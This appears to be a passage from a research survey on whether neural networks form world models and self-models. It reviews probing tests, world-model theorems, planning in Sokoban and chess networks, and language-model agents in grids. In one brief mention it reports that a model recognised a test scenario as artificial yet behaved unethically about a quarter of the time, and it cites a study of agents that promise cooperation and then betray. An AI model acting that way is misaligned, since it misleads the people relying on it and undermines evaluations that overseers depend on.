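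A network with any of these failures could still have an incomplete world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents only the robot's place on a floor plan. This leaves out almost everything about the room, but it is enough to steer the robot. Similarly, a network might represent just enough of an Othello board to find the legal moves. Conversely, a program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up every possible sequence of moves in a table, but few people would say it has a model of the game.

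The disagreement is partly about what a world model is for. If the question is whether a network does more than store correlations between moves, successful edits in ordinary Othello answer it, even if the network fails in rare positions. If someone wants to rely on the network for detours, unusual positions or new tasks, then what it leaves out matters just as much. A claim that a network has a world model should therefore come with the following evidence:

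- A simple probe reads the state from new examples, and the same kind of probe fails when the labels are random.
- The probe does clearly better on the trained network than on the raw input or an untrained network.
- Editing the state produces the output that would be correct for the new state and leaves unrelated predictions intact. Where no such edit is available, removing the information at least does more damage than removing the same number of random directions.
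- The network behaves consistently when different histories lead to the same state, including unusual histories and ones chosen to cause mistakes.
- The claim specifies which facts the network represents, at which layers it uses them, and for which tasks.

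## What would a model of oneself be, and why would training produce one?

Researchers have mostly probed networks for facts about a board, a maze, a city or a text, but they can use the same probes to look for facts about the network itself. At least five kinds of fact are worth looking for, though a probe for any of them can succeed for reasons unrelated to a self-model.

| Fact about the system | What a probe would learn to predict | What else could explain its success |
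|---|---|---|
| Its place in the environment | Which cell of a maze the agent occupies | The agent's body is one more object on the map |
| Its coming actions | Which move it will make now, or several steps from now | The situation determines the move |
| The effects of its actions | Which state would follow from each possible action, including ones it never takes | The action has the same effect whoever takes it |
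| Which outputs are its own | Whether the system or someone else produced each part of a record | Differences in style or formatting |
| Its internal states | A fact about its computation, such as how uncertain it is about an answer | The input gives the fact away, as a hard question would |

The border between world and self is least clear for the effects of actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* notes that in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, a "world model" normally covers both the state of the environment and how actions change it. That seems right for a button that opens a door no matter who presses it. But a robot that represents how far its own arm reaches is also representing something about itself.

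### Why coming actions are too easy to find

A network computes its action from its activations, so a probe placed just before the output will always find the action there. The same is true of any system that acts, however simple, so finding the action there is not evidence of a self-model.

Probing earlier in the computation doesn't solve the problem. If an agent's policy depends only on the state of the environment, a probe that can decode the state can also compute the action, even if the network hasn't yet done so.

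Two agents start in cell 1 of a corridor with five cells, numbered from left to right, and walk right. Agent A turns back at the wall in cell 5, while agent B always turns back at cell 3. Both represent the corridor perfectly and in the same way.

When A and B are both in cell 2, facing right, they both move next to cell 3. A then moves on to cell 4, while B turns back to cell 2. B's activations at cell 3 have to favour "left" for it to turn, but that is part of computing the current move. B's activations represent more than the map only if they predict the turn while B is still in cell 1 or 2.

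Even an accurate probe would not show that B has a model of itself. Suppose researchers train a probe on B's activations to predict where B will be two moves later. The probe can succeed even if B represents only its current cell and direction, because in the training examples "cell 2, facing right" always leads back to cell 2. The probe's weights then store the habit, and B's activations need not contain it.

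### Four tests

Researchers could separate the habit from the map by changing the policy and keeping the state the same. They could train B a little further, until it turns back at cell 4 instead, and then apply the old probe without refitting it. When B is in cell 2, facing right, it will now be in cell 4 two moves later. If B's activations contain only the map, the probe will still predict cell 2. If the prediction changes to cell 4, the activations must contain something about the new habit. A wrong prediction would be harder to interpret, because the extra training might have changed how B represents the habit.

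Researchers could also force an action that the agent would not take. Suppose they push B from cell 3 into cell 4 just as it is about to turn. Its representation of its position should change to cell 4, but a record of its own choice should still be "left". Forced actions also help test whether an agent represents the effects of its actions. An agent that represents only how its walks usually go may be unable to predict anything useful about cell 4, but one that represents what a step to the right does should predict the result of the push.

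A third test compares the system with others. If B watches A walk down the corridor and B's activations wrongly predict that A will turn at cell 3, B has learned something about walkers in general. A self-model should predict the turn for B but not for A. It should also predict B's behaviour better than a separate network given the same examples of that behaviour, since that network could have learned the habit only by observing B.

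Finally, researchers can edit B's activations in cell 2 until the probe predicts that B will walk on to cell 5. If B then does so, the edited state affects its behaviour. But that state might be a stored instruction about when to turn. To find out whether B uses it as a prediction about itself, researchers need to test another decision that would depend on that prediction. Suppose cell 2 contains a heavy key to a door in cell 5. B has no use for the key because it always turns back before the door. If the edit makes B pick up the key, B is using a prediction of its later behaviour to decide what to do now.

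### Does prediction require a self?

Ordinary pretraining arguably gives a network no reason to represent itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 proposal for a safe AI system, suggested that a system trained only to fill in missing data could build a detailed model of the world without any concept of "me". A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, has to represent its own actions.

When a network learns from existing text, the next token is the same whatever the network predicts, so its outputs have no effects that it could learn about. But an agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, so it will predict its observations badly if it ignores its own actions.

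Othello-GPT is a particularly clear example of a model whose training data gave it no policy of its own to represent. Its main training games consisted of random legal moves, and its predictions never changed a game.

Acting can also create a need to tell one's own outputs from other people's. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. If the model watches the expert open box 1, it should conclude that the prize is there:

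P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking one at random, and again picks box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, its probability that the prize is in box 1 rises to 1, although it has learned nothing. It should not count its own choice as evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.5 until the box is open. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence that they are.

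Here the action doesn't change where the prize is, unlike the swap in the earlier example with two hidden states, which changes the state. The model needs information about who chose the box to infer what the choice reveals.

The problem disappears if the model can see where the prize is, because then nobody's choice adds any information. The same is true in Othello, where the moves determine the board whoever made them. So a model that acts needs to recognise its own outputs only if something relevant is hidden and other people's actions carry information about it.

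The claim that predictors have no use for a self-model faces several objections. One reader of the 2019 proposal replied that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. Even under the proposal, the system would read about itself in the news and model itself as it models anything else. The proposal assumes that the system would not recognize itself in this model, but gives no method for guaranteeing this.

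Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models affect their future inputs, but slowly. People publish text that a model wrote and carry out plans that it suggested, and some of the results end up in the training data of its successors. At the time, a new generation appeared about once a year. Kulveit et al. expected this feedback loop to tighten as developers trained models on their own conversations or updated them continuously, and predicted that models would become more self-aware as a result. They give the analogy of a person whose only sensory input is the pictures from dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves in the pictures, but waving a hand would work much better.

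The same argument appears in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a blog post that preceded the paper and labels the argument speculative. One commenter objected that the loop is already closed, since every token a model writes becomes part of its next input. That is true when a model generates text, but in pretraining the earlier tokens come from the data, so the weights never adapt to the effects of the model's own outputs. Post-training can change this, because it often rewards a model for text it generated.

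The argument about incentives therefore seems right about pretraining on fixed data, but it can't show that a pretrained network has no self-model. Predicting a human author may require representing what the author plans to write, and the network could later use the same computations on its own text. The argument also can't show that every agent has a self-model, because an agent with good observations may need only a simple policy.

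### What the theorems guarantee

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how actions change its environment. They assume the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and rules that don't change over time. They also assume the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Its chance of achieving each goal with up to n successive parts must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

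Their proof works out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that a robot slips with some probability p whenever it steps on a patch of ice, and that its goal allows it two options:

- press the left button, then step on the ice ten times and slip at most k times;
- press the right button, then step on the ice ten times and slip more than k times.

Which button is better depends on p. If p is 0.3, the chance of slipping at most twice is 38%, so the right button is better for k = 2. The chance of slipping at most three times is 65%, so the left button is better for k = 3. An optimal robot would switch buttons between k = 2 and k = 3 only if p were between about 0.26 and 0.36, so anyone who watches it press buttons can estimate p without seeing the ice.

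More steps narrow the range. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals have up to 101 parts, the error is at most about 0.07. In an experiment with agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The method's estimates were still good on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

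*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be less than one half and gives a looser bound.

The theorem covers only one of the five targets, the effects of actions. It recovers the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and doesn't require the agent to represent which action it will choose. An agent could meet the standard by planning as if all its later moves will be optimal, without representing its own habits. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't establish whether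 a simple probe could read the information from the activations.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state, a limit that matters for predictors. Even perfect behaviour by such an agent doesn't reveal the probabilities, so the agent need not have learned them.

In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued more broadly that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the original theorem shows only that such a regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, which could mean doing the same thing in every state.

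Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a new version. They assume that time passes in steps and that nothing happens at random. An agent is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable set of conditions forever. Let R be a set of pairs (x, y) of agent states and environment states that lies within the acceptable set and that the system never leaves. An observer can then say that an agent in state x believes that the environment is in one of the states

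ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and that in R its heater is on only when the room is below 22. The state "on" then amounts to a belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new sensor readings.

The theorem holds for every good regulator because its requirements for a model are so weak. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, but it still satisfies the theorem. Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial, and they stress that the observer chooses the interpretation. Their theorem even covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature, but the model it guarantees is still of the environment.

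Other theorists have studied idealised agents that do predict themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes one called Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own strategy. It predicts its later moves with a self-model instead of planning them, predicts their results with an environment model, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. Such an agent would leave the key in cell 2 if its self-model predicted that it would turn back at cell 3. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the original proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally made unjustified assumptions. The paper suggests fixing this by having the agent sometimes try random actions.

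*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. One benefit is that such an agent can learn about others that resemble it. Suppose two identical copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under standard game theory, each should defect. If the copies are agents of the kind this theory describes, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and cooperate.

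This differs from the similar-looking mistake in the frog example because two copies choose alike by running the same program, whereas a random choice of box has no connection to where the prize is. Whether an agent should learn from its own actions depends on why it took them, which is a reason to have a self-model. But both theories build self-prediction into the design, so they show what a self-model would be useful for, not that ordinary training produces one.

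### An experiment with a small network that acts

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) tests when a network comes to represent its own actions. The network is a GRU (a recurrent network, which carries its state from one step to the next) rather than a transformer, and it has fewer than 100,000 parameters. It receives a few wave-like signals, usually four, and predicts their next values. When it acts, it produces a number *a*, and the program adds 2*a* to the first signal.

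Ye measures how much it helps to know the action with a quantity called agency gain:

agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

Over five training runs, a predictor that received the action had an error about 84% lower than one that didn't. This is expected, because the action is the number that disturbs the signal. The reduction was as high as 99% when the actions were random. So agency gain measures how much an action matters for prediction, and a large gain doesn't imply a self-model.

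Ye's more interesting question is whether a network that can use its action in this way also keeps a readable record of having acted. The network acted in bursts, and Ye trained it directly to represent whether a burst had ended within the last 50 steps. A linear probe still recognised only 12.3% of these moments. Ye calls this the "encoding gap". After Ye gave the network an additional input, the figure rose to 56.5%. The input was a running average of the size of recent actions:

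trace now = 0.95 × previous trace + 0.05 × |a|

However, this trace is already a record of recent actions. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the network built a self-model, since a probe should not be able to read the fact it tests for directly from the input. The improvement shows that this network didn't retain information about its actions well by itself and did better when given a record of them. A transformer differs because it can attend to its earlier outputs as long as they are in the context.

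In another experiment, Ye trained two networks to represent whether they were acting at that moment. One network's actions depended on its own state, while random noise with similar statistics replaced the actions of the other, which served as a control. Accuracy reached 95.3% in the first network and 91.9% in the control. Ye then removed this training signal, froze all the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was 94.9% in the network that controlled its actions but 53.9%, close to chance, in the control.

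The experiment doesn't establish Ye's conclusion that a network maintains a representation of itself only if the representation helps it to predict. Training can't remove a useless representation while the weights are frozen. The drop must have come from a change in the control network's inputs or state, or from a classifier that had never found a stable pattern. Ye also notes that the current action stays visible in the signal, so the first network could have detected it there. For a different fact, whether the network had acted recently, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% after the training signal stopped. Most of these results come from a single training run.

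### Actions as beliefs, and the "functional self"

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a language model has no separate goals and only makes predictions, some of which come true because the model makes them. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely when the system holds it:

P(B | the system believes B) > P(B)

Some beliefs are self-fulfilling. Someone who believes "I will pick up that glass of water" will normally do it, whereas the sun will rise whatever anyone believes. A goal is a belief, such as "I will be hydrated", that the system considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions.

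The post also argues that training might produce a self-model because post-training rewards models for responding as people want, so they have to represent what people expect of them, including how people see them. As evidence, it cites tests in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that a scenario was artificial but still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. According to the post, the model continued the scenario in the way that fitted it best.

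That explanation may be right, but it doesn't require a self-model. A model would write the same thing if it predicted what any AI in such a story would do. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to find cases in which this model behaves differently from a typical AI, then check whether its activations predict the difference.

The definition of an action also has problems. Believing "I will be hydrated" makes being hydrated more likely too, although that is a consequence of an action. The post tries to fix this by counting only the smallest set of beliefs through which all the others affect behaviour. It acknowledges that it has no full mathematical model and no good account of long-term goals, such as when a child hopes to win an Olympic medal but doesn't expect to. A commenter added that representing oneself, others, and others' views of oneself takes more computation at every level,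 so a limited system should stop early and tolerate some inconsistency.

Another difficulty is that every next-token prediction by a language model fits the definition. If the prompt is "New Orleans is in", for example, raising the probability of "Louisiana" makes the model more likely to write it. A probe of the activations just before the output is certain to find the action, so the proposal is testable only for predictions about what the model will do later.

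Some researchers instead look for a "functional self", a lasting cluster of values, preferences and habits that goes deeper than the assistant character a model learns in post-training or any role a prompt gives it. Such a self might differ from the assistant character or be identical to it, or the model might have only a collection of roles with nothing stable underneath.

A self-model is a system's representation of what it is like. Agent B has a perfectly stable habit whether or not anything in its activations predicts it. Similarly, a language model could have lasting preferences without representing them, or represent preferences it doesn't have. Even an accurate self-model might have no influence on what the language model does. If researchers can find the representation, editing it and checking whether behaviour changes would help settle whether it has any influence.

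## Do trained agents represent where they are and what they will do?

An agent's location is the easiest fact about it to label, because the game records it at every step. In *Probing for Consciousness in Machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2024) trained agents by reinforcement learning in MiniHack, a set of small levels based on the computer game NetHack. Each agent had to find a staircase in a room of 15 by 15 squares. Some rooms also contained three monsters, 15 hidden traps that teleported the agent to a random square, or both.

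The first agents saw the whole map, so a probe that found their position might only have found a copy of the input. The researchers then let new agents see only a small patch around themselves and gave them a recurrent memory. They also left out positions close enough to the edge for the wall to be visible. Nonlinear probes of the memory predicted the row and column separately, with these accuracies:

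| Agent's view | Chance | Empty room | Monsters | Traps | Monsters and traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 squares | 9.1% | 37.3% | 67.4% | 47.2% | 30.5% |
| 3 × 3 squares | 7.7% | 59.7% | 54.8% | 36.2% | 30.3% |

Linear probes scored about 2 to 7 points lower.

The patch looks the same on every square in the middle of an empty floor, so to track its position there, an agent has to combine its memory of a landmark, such as a wall, with the moves it has made since seeing it. Teleportation should disrupt this. With the smaller view, accuracy was lowest in the rooms with traps, as expected. With the larger view, however, accuracy was lower in the empty room than in the room with only traps. The researchers do not explain this difference.

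Chance is a weak baseline because it assumes that the agent visits every square equally often. The study includes no interventions and no comparison with an untrained recurrent network, which might also retain traces of recent observations. The results make it likely that the agents track their position, but don't show how well they track it or whether they use that information.

Immertreu and colleagues conclude that their agents have rudimentary models of both the world and themselves. The claim about self-models goes too far. An agent that tracks its position from its own moves needs a record of those moves, but not a representation of how it chooses them. A chess program tracks its own king in the same way as its opponent's. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports that some units in a network responded to the agent's own location, others only to its partner's,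 and others to both. The network distinguishes the agent from its partner, but a map with two labelled objects would do so too.

### Plans in Sokoban

The best evidence on whether agents represent their future actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The agent learned from rewards alone, over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in search procedure.

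The agent is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It has three layers, and each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 activations for every square. Before each move, the network goes through all its layers three times, and each pass is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square:

- from which side the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
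- in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

The correct labels depend on what happens later in the game, so the researchers let the agent finish each level and then labelled the earlier steps. Each probe received only the 32 activations for the square in question. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same kind of probe the raw contents of the square.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which they computed for each label from precision P (how many of the squares given that label by the probe really have it) and recall R (how many of the squares with that label the probe finds):

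F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the second layer, the F1 scores for the next push were between 0.91 and 0.93 for all four directions, and those for the agent's own steps were about 0.82. The baseline for pushes scored 0.31 for "right" and zero for the other three directions. The baseline for steps scored 0.23 for "right" and zero for the rest.

This baseline is very weak, because the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about what will happen there. When the baseline probes also received the eight surrounding squares as input, their scores rose to between 0.33 and 0.42, depending on the direction, still far below those of the probes of the agent's memory. The memory probes improved much less with the wider input, so the agent seems to store the information about a square at that square's position in its memory.

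When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues call these paths the agent's plan, and they watched it develop from tick to tick. Several paths grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from the side it needed to push from. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced it.

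The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan came to match the agent's later behaviour better, although the board had not changed. At about the stage of training when the plan became readable, the agent also began to solve more levels when given extra time.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent follows the plan, the researchers built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. As in the linear edits of Othello-GPT, they added the probes' vectors to the activations. They added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for the direction that leads along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. In one set of 200 levels, the agent could walk along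 either of two routes, and in another, it could push a box along either of two routes. As controls, the researchers added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained directions did much better on average than the random ones, whose success rates varied a lot from one set to the next. When "never" was added to the short route, the agent had to complete the long route as well as avoid the short one, and in the researchers' examples, the rest of the decoded plan changed to fit the edit. This suggests that the edit did more than put the agent off the short route. The edits to box routes also changed where the agent walked, since it has to stand on the correct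 side of a box to push it. So the agent uses the plan for boxes to work out its own movements.

### A plan stored by place

A plan could also be a timed list, such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues looked for such a list by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a whole layer's memory as input and had 64 times as many weights as the probes for single squares, but they did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. The researchers conclude that the agent doesn't plan this way.

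The agent seems to organize its plan more by square than by time step. The plan might represent "the next box to leave this square goes right", for example, without giving a time. If two boxes each have a route to a target, the plan doesn't determine which one the agent will push first, so a probe cannot simply read off the action the agent will take six steps from now. An advantage of storing the plan by square is that it stays correct after a wasted step, which would shift every later entry in a timed list.

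Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found these signs without probes in another network of the same design. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high value on a square usually means the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number by only 10.5%.

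The network does encode some information about order. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels stores the second box's direction in advance, and that direction moves to another set once the first box has passed. Separate channels encode the agent's next action.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that build the plan. One group of weights copies a high value in a "right" channel to the next square on the right, where a box lands when pushed right. The weights therefore encode part of what each action does. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a dead-end path and erase it, so another route can replace it. The network was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4.

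This is unusually direct evidence that a network represents the effects of its actions, though these effects are facts about Sokoban rather than about the agent.

The plan is more than a representation of the board. A linear probe on one square's activations cannot compute a route around distant walls, so the network must have computed it. The plan also improves while the board stays the same. For the agent that always turns back at cell 3 of a corridor, the equivalent would be activations that already represent the turn while the agent is still in cell 1 or 2.

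The plan is less clearly a prediction about this particular agent. The agent still formed plans for the boxes when the researchers removed it from the level, which suggests that these plans represent how to solve the level. Any agent that solved it the same way would need the same plan. A better test for a self-model would use levels with two equally good solutions and check whether the plan shows in advance which one this agent prefers.

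### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for plans in the transformer used by the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations, but they studied the network alone. It outputs a probability for each legal move after one pass through its 15 layers. The network has one token position for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square.

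They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each has a single best line, which consists of the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They call this last move the third move. In one example, white sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and white gives checkmate with a rook on h4.

If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They changed the board slightly so that a different move was best, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. They then measured how much this lowered the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

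At layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role in the test, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The information then has to get from h4 to g6. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting this one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads link squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. Preventing the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square had at least as large an effect in 60% of the puzzles tested, which suggests that they help compute what the piece could do from there.

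Finally, a probe that compares pairs of squares identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but the researchers didn't test ordinary positions or whether the network compares several lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were only somewhat better than probes on a random network. Cruz also found positions in which the network considers two lines. Disrupting the squares that matter for one line often made it choose the other. The mechanism varies with the type of position. The attention head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square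 of the first move, and much less in other types.

None of this shows whether the network represents the moves it will make or just the best moves. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solves, so the two were the same. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers and found many puzzles in which a middle layer favours the winning move but the final output is a different move.

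They collected 8,648 such puzzles. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Probes still identified the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Patching and cutting attention had similar but somewhat smaller effects. So the network represents how the winning line would continue even when it is about to play something else.

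This counts against reading the look-ahead as a self-model. If it predicted the network's own behaviour, it should contain the quiet move and what follows it. The network may also represent that line, and researchers could probe for it. But the line they have found so far represents a good way to play from this position, and the last layers can override it.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe moves. When they edited the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training method isn't the cause, because the search that provides the network's training targets would put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the correct move in these positions.

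### A language model in a grid

Language models can also act as agents, usually after reasoning in writing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on finding its way through grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. Before each move, the prompt showed the entire grid as text, including the walls, the goal and the agent's position. The model then reasoned and chose one step.

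A nonlinear probe predicted what was in a cell from the model's activations and the cell's coordinates. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. On activations from before the model reasoned, the probe was right for about 70% to 76% of cells, depending on the size of the grid. A linear probe was right for only 39.1% at the grid size where the nonlinear probe was most accurate. The nonlinear probe nearly always marked the true cells of the agent and the goal, but it often marked neighbouring cells too. Its top prediction for each was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids.

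The decoded map doesn't explain the model's moves better than the real one. On average, about 87% of its moves were optimal on the real map and 82.5% on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which the researchers take as a sign that the model acted on a mistaken map. But an even larger share of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% depending on grid size, were right on the real one, so many of the decoded map's errors probably come from the probe.

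To look for plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten actions from its activations at three tokens. The transformer predicted all ten at once so that it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. Using activations from after the agent's reasoning, it predicted the next action correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences. At best, it got the first five actions all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, and the first seven 3.8% of the time.

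The 66.5% figure is weak evidence about a self-model. After reasoning, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the action it has chosen, so the missing third is due to the limits of the probe. Most of the model's moves are optimal, so the state of the grid is also a strong clue to the action. A baseline that predicts the action from the grid would therefore be fairer than random guessing, which is too low. The low scores for later actions are also hard to interpret, because the model will reason again before each one.

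After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map decoded from its activations fell from 75% to 60%, while its next action became easier to predict. Activations from before the reasoning were still better for predicting sequences of five or more actions. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the grid's layout and rough longer plans towards representing the immediate choice. Similarly, Okcu and colleagues found that their probes became less certain about a model's position after it had reasoned. But the probes read only a few tokens, and the model can still look back at the grid in the prompt, so it may not have lost the information.

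They tested causation, but only with coarse edits. They moved the agent or the goal to produce a second grid with a different best move, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Copying at the grid tokens amounts to showing the model the other grid, and copying at the token before the answer probably carries over an action the model has already chosen, so neither result shows that the model uses the decoded map or plan.

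The study found a habit that could be used in a better test. In grids with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key on it 67.3% of the time. When there was only one key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. A map and a shortest-path rule wouldn't predict these choices. The next step would be to check whether probes can predict them before the model reasons, and more accurately than an outside predictor can.

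### What others will do

Researchers can also look for a self-model by comparing how an agent represents its own intentions with how it represents those of others. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) builds on the Sokoban work with an experiment in which two agents each had to reach the end of one of three corridors. Each agent knew its own goal but could learn the other's only by watching it move. If they entered a narrow passage together, both lost points.

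Linear probes predicted the partner's corridor from an agent's memory with an F1 score of 0.344 at the start, close to random guessing among three corridors, and 0.903 by the fifth step. But the partner's position may have revealed its destination by then, and the experiment did not include a probe of the raw observations for comparison. Adding the probe's directions to the memory slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next actions but not where it went. Only one of the three directions had a larger effect than a random direction. So the partner's intention could be decoded from the agent's memory, but there is no good evidence that the agent used it or represented more than the partner's movements.

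The two agents also shared weights. One agent might predict the other by running part of its own policy from the other's position, or the probe might pick up features that the network normally uses to choose its own route. A better experiment would train the agents separately and give them different habits, then compare probes for each agent's own next choice with probes for its partner's next choice.

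Researchers can also train an agent explicitly to model its partner. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains an agent to predict its partner's hidden activations, and uses the same network for both agents during training so that their activations are comparable. These predictions could help agents coordinate, but this approach doesn't show that agents would develop such a model without the extra training.

Probes may also find the goal of an agent that the model is only predicting. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a transformer learned to predict the behaviour of agents that visit a series of places in a grid. The data didn't label these destinations, but linear probes identified the current one about 50% of the time in the later layers, up from 30% in the earlier ones. At that stage, the transformer had no goals of its own, so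 the probes were identifying those of the agents in the data.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) examined language-model agents that could promise to cooperate and then betray each other. It compared probes of the agents' activations with a classifier that saw only facts stated in the prompt, such as the agent's assigned character and both players' past behaviour. This is the right kind of baseline for separating an intention from the situation, but the prompt also stated the action the agent had decided on, and the probes read the activations as the agent declared that action. The probes could therefore succeed even if the agent had no lasting representation of an intention. Reading the activations earlier, while the agent is still writing its promise, would be a stronger test.

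## Do language models represent what they are about to write?

A language model acts by writing tokens. In any system that acts, a probe just before the output will always find the next action, so evidence of planning has to concern tokens further ahead. The model produces one token at a time, but attention can retrieve activations from earlier positions, so what the network computes at one token could guide the text many tokens later.

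### Tokens further ahead

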